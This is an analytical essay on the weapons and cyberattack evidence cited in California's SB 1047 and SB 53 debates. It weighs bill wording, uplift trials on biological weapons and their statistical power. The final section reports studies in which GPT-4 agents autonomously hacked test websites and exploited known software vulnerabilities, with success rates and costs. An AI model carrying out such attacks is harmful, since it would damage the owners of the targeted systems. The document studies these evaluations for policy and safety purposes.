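# Weapons and cyberattack evidence in the debates over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

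## The two bills and the harms they defined

SB 1047 and SB 53 were California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, a lighter bill focused on disclosure, passed in September 2025 and became law. Both bills identified frontier models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. They targeted rare and very large harms, above all weapons that kill many people and cyberattacks that cause hundreds of millions of dollars or more in damage. No AI model had caused such a harm at the time of the debates, so the two sides argued over indirect evidence, mostly experiments with volunteers and tests that developers ran on their own models.

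### From introduction to signature

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that propose or promote it. SB 1047 had three, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors.

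Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and it met almost no recorded opposition in the Senate. LegiScan's legislative tracking record, *CA SB1047* (2024), shows four Senate committee votes without a single no, followed by a floor vote of 32 to 1 on 21 May. Two Assembly committees then approved it, by 8 to 0 on 18 June and 9 to 1 on 2 July. Significant resistance appeared only when the full Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, by 49 to 15 according to Wiener's office that day and 48 to 16 in the official roll call. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 29 August. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, questioning in his veto message whether the size of a model was the right measure of its danger.

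After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener meanwhile introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025. FastDemocracy's *SB 53* (2025) still listed it in early July under the title "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute was a planned public computing cluster that had also been part of SB 1047. The Senate passed this early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Economic Security California Action was again a sponsor, according to the same analysis.

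The unanimous vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic harm, because the bill changed so much after it. The governor's experts released their final report in June. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener amended SB 53 in July into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Assembly passed the expanded bill by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8 the next day, according to FastDemocracy (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The new law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.

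### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of SB 1047 that went to the governor applied chiefly to "covered models" whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol with a procedure for testing it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.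 From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Attorney General could sue, and where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

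No model known at the time reached the threshold. Wiener defended it with an argument based on safety testing, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), its analysis for the 2 April hearing. He wrote that the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25 operations. Tests suggested that these models did not yet have the dangerous abilities in question, but that they showed "warning signs" that much larger models might. His own account also included a point that weakens this argument, which is that a model's average performance rises predictably with training computation, but its performance on any one task rises less predictably. Helping somebody build a weapon is a specific task, so tests on the models of 2024 could support the bill only by extrapolation.

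In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it was "possible, but unlikely" that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They also acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless. Their answer was to let a state body revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

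### Three wordings of the same harm

The central term in the March 2024 text was "hazardous capability", a model's ability to enable one of a list of mass harms. Developers had to determine whether they could reasonably exclude such a capability, with a margin for safety. By August the list defined "critical harm", and the test of a model's part in that harm had changed twice. The table gives the March wording as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, the amendments the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in June, and the enrolled text. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

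| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's part | Enables the harm in a way "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | "Caused or enabled" the harm | "Caused or materially enabled" the harm |
| CBRN weapons | Creation or use of a weapon that results in mass casualties | Same | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it |
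| Crimes by the model itself | At least $500 million of damage through autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through what would be a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight |
| Publicly available information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if "otherwise publicly accessible" | Excluded if "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model |

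Every version ended with a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. The weapons clause did not change between March and August. The cyberattack clause kept its $500 million figure but became narrower. A model that only explains how a class of attack works would probably fall outside the later phrase "precise instructions", a limit the March wording did not have. The enrolled text does not define "mass casualties" or "materially", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths and how large a contribution were enough.

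The June amendment matters most for the argument over evidence. Assembly staff wanted to drop the phrase "significantly more difficult" because they thought it exempted too much. Their example was an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover it, because the person who built it could have stabbed people just as easily without it. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore limited the exemption to information, and Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing, as a CalMatters transcript shows.

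Staff called their own solution imperfect. They worried, among other things, that information on the internet might itself have come from another advanced AI model, and would then excuse the next model that provided it. The enrolled wording partly addresses this by counting only sources other than a covered model. It also adds the term "ordinary person", which suggests that a fact available only to a specialist with library access would no longer qualify as public.

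### Marginal risk

All three wordings rely on what researchers call marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. A chatbot that lists the ingredients of a nerve agent adds little risk if an encyclopedia carries the same list, however alarming the transcript looks. But a model that reveals no secrets may add a good deal of risk if it spots the error in a beginner's failed procedure or pulls together facts scattered over forty papers.

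The March wording included marginal risk in the definition of the harm. Evidence that a model could help with a weapon was not enough; someone also had to show how hard it would be to cause the same harm without the model. An opponent could therefore accept every alarming test result and still deny that the model had a hazardous capability.

The enrolled text makes a narrower comparison, which affects weapons and hacking differently. Under the March wording, a model that assembles scattered facts would count if the assembly made a weapon significantly easier to produce. Under the enrolled wording, the answer depends on whether "information" means each separate fact or the assembled whole, which the text does not resolve. The exclusion for public information hardly applies to a model that carries out a cyberattack, even if every technique it uses is in a textbook, because the model supplies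 action rather than information.

Both the March text and the enrolled one compare a covered model with a world that has no *covered* models, rather than a world that has no AI. That baseline still includes every chatbot below the threshold, so it would have risen as ordinary models improved. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a search engine therefore makes a slightly different comparison from the statutory one.

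### The evidence available

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it has done in use. The simplest kind is a set of several hundred questions on a subject such as virology or chemistry, with an answer key and sometimes the scores of human experts for comparison. More elaborate versions give the model software tools and a task that takes many steps. Developers run these tests partly because of promises they have made. Several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards.

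The usual evaluation of hacking capability is the capture-the-flag test, or CTF, which began as a competition for human security specialists. The organisers plant a weakness in a program or server and hide a string of characters, the flag, behind it. The solver must find and exploit the weakness to read the string. The test can be scored without a judge because an answer counts only if it gives the correct flag, however fluent it is. Evaluators usually report the share of challenges solved at each level of difficulty, from school competitions up to professional ones.

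An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then set everyone the same task. Ideally the graders do not know which group each volunteer was in. The difference between the groups' average scores is the uplift. Because it has a control group, this design addresses marginal risk directly. It is also slow and expensive, which keeps the groups small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. A statistically insignificant result may mean that the model did not help, or that there were too few volunteers to detect the help it gave. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make an actual weapon, so they have them write a plan or do harmless laboratory work instead.

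Much of this evidence reaches the public through system cards, the reports in which developers publish a model's safety test results. A card's strength as evidence depends on the tests it reports. The developer picks those tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and chooses how much to publish. SB 1047 would have required records that a third party could use to repeat the tests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries, and a clause in AGORA's copy of the law allows them to do this in a system card.

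### From a test score to a mass harm

A model might answer 80 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. That score is relevant to a critical harm only if it reflects an ability that is useful outside the test and someone with access to the model is willing to misuse that ability. The attempt must also succeed and cause enough harm to meet the statute's threshold.

Scores on capability evaluations and capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may have seen the questions in training, or may recall facts about a pathogen without being able to help someone whose cell culture has just died. It may also score too low because it refused to answer or because the evaluators prompted it badly. SB 1047 took account of underestimation. Its March text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the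 model, and the enrolled text required developers to describe how their tests dealt with such modifications. A CTF is a better measure of real ability than an examination because the model has to carry out the exploit. However, the weakness is put there deliberately, the solver knows there is something to find, and most CTFs have no defender who notices the intrusion and cuts the connection.

None of these tests measures whether anyone is willing to misuse a model. That evidence comes from police and intelligence work, the history of terrorism and crime, and developers' records of what their users attempt. Criminal groups and governments attack computer systems every day, but very few groups have ever tried to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon. A model acting on its own could cause harm without a willing person, and the bill covered that case in a separate clause on crimes by the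 model itself.

Uplift studies test whether a model would help someone assumed to be willing to cause harm. They measure success only up to the written plan or laboratory step that the volunteers complete. They usually don't test whether someone could obtain materials, produce enough of the agent, deliver it and evade the authorities. The volunteers also differ from attackers in that they have only a few hours or weeks and no strong reason to persist.

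The scale of the harm is the hardest thing to test. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the $500 million threshold "would be extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing", and recommended removing it for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. The Legislature kept the figure. The cost of an attack on a power company depends on how many customers lose power and how fast engineers restore it, and a developer cannot learn either by examining the model.

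These steps multiply, so the importance of a large effect at one step depends on the others. The expected number of mass harms in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the chance that a success reaches the statutory scale. In an invented example that ignores the last factor, if ten groups a year try to make a weapon and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a model that doubles their chances adds one success per century on average. If a thousand groups a year attack infrastructure at the same odds, the same doubling adds one success per year. An uplift study could produce the same result in both cases.

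Only some of SB 1047's provisions required evidence about every step from a model's abilities to actual harm. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm, which is mostly a question about ability that tests can do a good deal to answer. The bill also banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and judging that risk requires estimating who would attack and how often they would succeed. To enforce the ban before any disaster had happened, the Attorney General would probably have had to prove those later steps with evidence that a developer's test results do not contain.

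## Biology and chemistry studies cited over weapons risk

When the Assembly took up the expanded SB 53 in July 2025, the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) relied on two experiments to explain why an AI model might help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. These were a 2022 experiment on chemical weapons and a 2023 experiment on biological weapons. Neither had a comparison group, so neither could measure uplift. Two studies that did compare people with and without a model had been public since January 2024, shortly before Wiener introduced SB 1047. One came from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the other from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Neither found a statistically significant effect, but both were too small to rule out a substantial one.

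### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

The chemical-weapons experiment began as preparation for a conference talk. Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series, brings scientists together with arms control officials, and its organisers ask speakers what harm their research could do. For the 2021 meeting, a team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for drugs, took software that proposes new molecules and changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the software produced 40,000 candidate molecules, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in 2022.

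Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) recount in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the output included the nerve agent VX and thousands of similar structures that the software predicted would be more toxic. They wrote as organisers of the conference, and one of them also co-authored Urbina's paper.

The figure of 40,000 counts predictions, and nobody made or tested the molecules. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points this out and concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but not how toxic any particular molecule was. A search for the highest predicted toxicity also tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the software has overestimated, so some of the most alarming candidates would probably be less dangerous than predicted.

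The experiment had no human participants and did not compare the software with anything an attacker could already use. Brackmann and colleagues called it a wake-up call but made the comparison themselves, drawing on "No chemical killer AI (yet)", a published reply to Urbina's paper. They wrote that production methods for traditional chemical weapons are known and partly published, and that following them is easier than developing a method for a new molecule. A small group that wanted a chemical weapon in 2022 already had enough candidate molecules but lacked materials, equipment and skill, which a longer list of molecules does not provide.

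Committee staff described the experiment in two sentences under the heading "Risks of Frontier Models". They wrote that the system had generated 40,000 "potential chemical warfare agents", including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. The word "potential" is accurate, but a legislator could easily overlook it, and staff did not mention that the molecules existed only on a computer.

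Urbina's team used a specialised tool built to design drugs. SB 53 would not have covered it, because the bill applied to general-purpose models, which the July text defined as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model might one day help an untrained person operate such a tool, which would connect the experiment to the bill, but the team did not test that. If anything, the result supports the objection in Newsom's veto of SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones.

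### The MIT classroom exercise of 2023

The evidence on biological weapons involved general-purpose chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without a scientific background, in three groups of three or four, tried to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The groups could use several chatbots, including GPT-4, which was limited to 25 questions.

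Within the hour, the chatbots named four viruses that experts regard as possible pandemic threats. They outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and directed the students to published laboratory protocols. The chatbots refused some requests but answered most, and one group met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues called their study "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They based the paper on what each group reported at the end, without detailed records of the conversations. The students had already heard experts lecture on biological risks, so they had a better idea of what to ask than most beginners would. Nobody checked whether the students understood the protocols, and the exercise involved no laboratory work.

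Most importantly, no group did the same task with only a search engine. The students could also search the internet on their own devices during the exercise, so the results do not fully separate what the chatbots contributed from what the students found elsewhere. The exercise is compatible with either small or large uplift. If a fourth group with only a search engine had found the same viruses and protocols in 90 minutes, the chatbots would have saved half an hour, but if that group had still been lost after a week, the same transcripts would be evidence of large uplift.

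It does show that a non-scientist could obtain relevant information quickly and that the safeguards of 2023 did little to stop it. It is unclear whether that would have counted under SB 1047, which excluded public information. The protocols were in published papers, so any help from the chatbots came from selecting and explaining them, and the enrolled text did not settle whether that kind of help counted.

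Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attributed this mainly to the lack of publicly known viruses that would reliably cause a pandemic, and they predicted that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. That prediction assumes that written instructions and outside help can largely replace laboratory skill, which an hour-long classroom exercise could not test.

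Their recommendations also went well beyond the subject of the California bills. They wanted outside experts to evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3, a far lower threshold than the 10^26 operations in SB 1047 and SB 53. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order, a safeguard that would work whether or not an attacker had used a chatbot.

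Committee staff hedged somewhat when they summarised the exercise for legislators. They wrote that chatbots could enable untrained people to create biological weapons "at least in theory", and that the findings suggested models "could lower barriers to accessing sensitive biotechnological knowledge". The exercise supports the second statement if lowering barriers means making the knowledge more convenient to access.

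The middle of the summary is less accurate. Staff wrote that the chatbots "generated detailed protocols", but Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots had pointed students to already-published protocols. Staff added that the protocols would help someone understand how to disperse the pathogens most effectively, but the paper reports no findings on dispersal. Staff also left out the paper's statement that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. Each change makes the chatbots' contribution look larger, and the point about existing protocols bears directly on marginal risk.

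### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared teams with and without AI, which the classroom exercise had not done. They ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an attacker, with 15 teams of three. Each team planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. Four teams had only the internet. The other eleven also had one of two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in their summer 2023 versions. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours.

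Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans' biological and operational feasibility separately on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaw). Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan rated 9 for biology and 1 for operations therefore scores √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. The lower score makes sense because excellent biology is no use to a group that cannot carry out the rest of the plan.

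The difference in viability scores between plans written with and without a model was not statistically significant. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to a secondhand figure from the vendor AI CERTs. The models gave some troubling answers, but Mouton and colleagues found that these generally matched information readily available on the internet.

The relevant sample size is the 15 plans the exercise produced. Using eight judges makes each plan's score more reliable but does not show how a different team would have done with the same tools. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably affected the results much more than access to a model did, and they recommended using more teams in future.

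The make-up of the teams also complicates the comparison between those with a model and those with only the internet. Twelve teams were each meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, and the researchers spread these teams evenly across the scenarios and tools. They added three other teams to see how prior knowledge affected the results. Two lacked substantial experience of biology and language models, and the third knew language models well but lacked biological or operational experience. All three had a model, and no internet-only team had a similar make-up, so an average that included them would mix the effect of having a model with the effect of not having a biologist.

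RAND claimed more than its result showed. The report's key findings state that attack planning "currently lies beyond" the models' capability frontier, but also that the research did not measure how far beyond, so a reader could not tell whether the next generation of models would close the gap. The abstract states that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, but the exercise measured the quality of plans, which is only one of the things that determine risk.

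Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted an even stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the results, because the exercise focused on writing a plan. Anyone who repeated it in a debate over legislation would be claiming more than 15 written plans could establish.

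### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had a larger sample and tested individuals. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25.

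Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks covering the stages of a biological attack from the first idea to release. Each task involved a different agent so that the answers together would not form a usable plan. Participants had up to five hours, and the median time was slightly over three. Expert graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. An accuracy score of 10 meant that the answer included every key step.

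| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. Participants with GPT-4 did not work faster, and their answers were no more innovative. OpenAI had treated an accuracy score of 8 as a threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not significant either. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

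OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of its model that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. The biologists' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the unrestricted model, or both. The trial did not test beginners with an unrestricted model, arguably the most worrying case. This omission is significant for the debate over SB 1047 because the bill's March 2024 text also counted abilities that appeared after someone had modified a model.

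Several other features of the design could have moved the results in either direction. Some participants with GPT-4 chose not to use it, which could hide part of its effect, and the model could not browse the web or use other tools. But participants with GPT-4 also wrote longer answers, and OpenAI noted that their higher completeness scores might reflect how much they wrote down rather than how much they found out.

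The internet-only participants found dangerous biological information more easily than the researchers had expected. Because biological terrorism has nonetheless been rare, OpenAI inferred that the main obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access and practical expertise. If that is right, even a large improvement in written answers might add little to the danger, and the trial tested for help where attackers needed it least. Neither OpenAI's trial nor RAND's exercise could show whether a model would help a beginner whose experiment kept failing.

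### What 25 people in each arm can detect

A result is usually called statistically significant if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time when the model has no effect. A result that misses this standard rules out more when the study has high statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size.

The statistical power of a trial like OpenAI's can be estimated from the number of participants. Differences are measured here in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores are spread around their average. With 25 people in each arm, random variation gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28 standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To reach that threshold 80 percent of the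 time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors. This equals about 0.8 standard deviations (2.8 × 0.28).

An effect that large would put the average person with a model ahead of roughly 79 percent of people without one. The table applies the same approximation to other effects.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result with 25 people per arm | People needed per arm for 80 percent power |
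|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | About 390 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 25 |
| 1.0 | 94% | 16 |

A trial of this size would fail more than half the time to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation, even though a model that improved performance that much would be a useful assistant by most standards.

Unlike the test in this example, OpenAI's tests were one-sided, meaning that they looked only for improvement, which makes an improvement easier to detect. But OpenAI also made many comparisons across tasks, measures and groups, so it used a Bonferroni correction to avoid false alarms. This correction sets a stricter standard for each comparison by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, the true effect would have to be nearly one standard deviation for a one-sided test to reach 80 percent power. OpenAI acknowledged that its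 sample could reveal only very large effects.

OpenAI reported in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that measure and made no correction. This does not prove uplift, because researchers who pick the most favourable measure after seeing the results will find false effects too often, but it does show that the finding of "no significant effect" depended on how the data were analysed. The biologists' gain of 0.88 points also cannot be compared directly with the threshold of 0.8 standard deviations. The gain would be large by this measure if individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, but fairly small if it were three points.

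RAND's exercise had much less statistical power. With four plans in one group and eleven in the other, the same approximation gives a detectable difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, and an exact calculation would give a higher figure because there were so few plans. Comparing teams within the same scenario might recover some precision, but hardly enough to detect a moderate effect. Walsh thought OpenAI's conclusion, like RAND's, might overstate what the study found.

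Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to OpenAI's conclusion on other grounds. He argued that a pandemic could do so much damage that even a tiny effect on somebody's ability to cause one would matter, and that a result for GPT-4 gave no assurance about GPT-5. His point about later models is sound. The argument from tiny effects is harder to use in deciding on a law, because it supports caution whatever the studies find. No trial of practical size could rule out a tiny effect, and a search engine or a good textbook presumably has one too.

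The effect of a null result therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under SB 1047's March text, a developer with only these two studies would have had difficulty reasonably excluding a hazardous capability, since neither ruled out moderate uplift. An opponent who thought the state should first demonstrate a danger could correctly say that the same studies had not done so.

A better test would first set the smallest uplift that would justify concern, then recruit enough people to tell whether the true effect is below it. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew where to set such a threshold for information about biological threats. It also observed that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, although in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

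### What committee staff cited

In January 2024, OpenAI's researchers had already distinguished studies showing that models could provide dangerous information, including the exercise by Soice and colleagues, from studies of whether models improved on other resources. They knew of only one earlier study of the second kind, by Mouton and colleagues.

Eighteen months later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited only the MIT exercise in the paragraph on biological weapons in its SB 53 analysis. Four pages on, the committee raised the question of marginal risk, quoting the governor's expert group. Staff answered with an illustration instead of a study, writing that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could "guide a user on how to manufacture a previously unknown pathogen". None of the three biology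 studies supports that claim. The MIT students asked about viruses already described in the scientific literature, and OpenAI stated that it had not tested whether GPT-4 could help create new threats.

In the debate over SB 1047, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also gave no source for their June 2024 judgement that GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had been public for more than four months and would have supported this cautious judgement without proving it. RAND's exercise was public by then too. Participants in the debate could therefore have used both studies, but staff relied on neither for the 2024 judgement or the 2025 paragraphs on weapons.

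By July 2025 the MIT exercise was two years old and the models it had used were no longer at the frontier, but its result was still relevant. If GPT-4 could find and explain published protocols in 2023, a more capable successor could presumably do the same, unless its developer had trained it to refuse. The null results of January 2024 had lost much of their value as reassurance, because a finding that GPT-4 gave no detectable help does not show that later models would give none.

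The exercise was nevertheless a poor choice as the only evidence. Newer material included the biology tests that OpenAI published with its o1 model, the Virology Capabilities Test, and an uplift trial by the AI developer Anthropic. Staff could also have cited the actual result of OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, a small average improvement that the researchers could not reliably distinguish from chance. That would have been a weaker but more accurate argument for SB 53 than the MIT anecdote, and still compatible with a bill that mainly required developers to disclose their tests.

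### The laboratory trial of 2026

None of the four studies tested whether a model helps people with physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. They published it in February 2026, after Newsom had signed SB 53, so it played no part in the debate over either bill.

Among novices with access to a model, 5.2 percent completed the core laboratory tasks, the study's main measure, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the two groups were as equal in size as possible, four people succeeded with a model and five without. More than nine in ten novices in each group failed, which is clear evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a success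 rate about 9 percentage points lower with a model to one about 6 points higher.

With so few successes, however, the trial provides much less information about relative changes. The results are compatible with a model cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. For a trial of this size to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the model would have needed to raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 22 percent. Relative changes matter because tripling even a low chance of success would triple the expected number of successful attacks, although nearly every attempt would still fail.

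After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled data from the separate tasks and estimated that novices with a model succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate of those without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more information than the nine successes alone, but it is weaker evidence than the measure they set beforehand, and the interval includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The most reasonable reading is that a modest benefit was somewhat more likely than none, and that a dramatic one was unlikely for ordinary laboratory tasks.

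The trial does not show what later models can do. A newer model might diagnose a failed experiment more reliably, or it might give better advice that a beginner still cannot carry out by hand. Only another laboratory trial would show which is true. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which appeared in the same month, concerns tasks that people do on a computer. Gains on such tasks would matter for planning and analysis but would not show that a novice could keep a cell culture alive.

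## Cyberattack tests and the $500 million damage clause

While SB 1047 was before the Legislature, researchers published five sets of results on whether AI models could hack into computers. In all five, the models worked as agents, meaning that software let a model run a command, read the result and choose the next command without a person directing it. The enrolled bill covered a model that conducts a cyberattack itself, so these tests came closer to the statutory language than the biology trials did. The hacking tests measured how often a model found or used a weakness. None estimated what an attack would cost its victims, although the bill's clause on critical infrastructure required either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

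### GPT-4 and known weaknesses

The earliest results came in February 2024, when Fang, Bindu and colleagues published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They built 15 isolated websites with weaknesses that they rated from easy to hard. They gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, six public documents about web hacking and detailed instructions, but did not tell it which weakness to look for. GPT-4 had five attempts per site, with ten minutes for each attempt.

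GPT-4 reached its goal at least once in five attempts on 11 of the 15 sites, or 73 percent, although only 43 percent of individual attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 43 percent chance, the model would have succeeded at least once on about 94 percent of the sites. Instead, it succeeded every time on two easy sites and never on four of the harder ones. Fang and colleagues suspected that the weaknesses on the two easy sites were common teaching examples that GPT-4 had seen many times in training. Counting one success in five also assumes that an attacker can fail four times unnoticed. The score fell from 73 to 13 percent when GPT-4 did not have the documents and detailed instructions.

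Fang and colleagues then tried the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen partly because they looked old and possibly unmaintained. The agent found one weakness, on a site that recorded no personal information, and the researchers reported no concrete harm. Their conclusion nevertheless called the results "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", which the experiment does not support. Finding one weakness in about 50 sites also doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knew how many of the sites had weaknesses.

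In April the same group moved on to real software. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known weaknesses that some users of the software would not yet have fixed. More than half were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers reproduced the weaknesses on isolated systems, which limited the set to open-source software and to cases they could get to work.

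When given the published descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 weaknesses within five attempts (87 percent), and 40 percent of single attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it identified the right weakness in a third of the cases but exploited only one. The 87 percent therefore measures how well GPT-4 could turn a public warning into a working attack. This ability endangers any organisation that installs updates late, but it is different from the ability to discover unknown weaknesses.

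GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven weaknesses that became public after its training data ended, so memory cannot explain most of the result. But the agent could also search the web, where it might have found published instructions for exploiting them.

Fang and colleagues compared the 87 percent with a score of zero for two widely used scanning programs. This comparison is weak because the programs cannot carry out an attack on their own and the researchers could not run them on several of the weaknesses. The study also did not measure uplift, because no human hackers did the tasks with and without GPT-4. The closest it came to measuring marginal risk was a cost estimate. A successful attack cost about $8.80 in model fees, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. For someone who already has the skill, spending an extra $16 hardly makes the attack "significantly more difficult"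 without the model, in the words of the March 2024 bill, though the saving could make many more attempts affordable. The study did not test what GPT-4 would do for someone without the skill.

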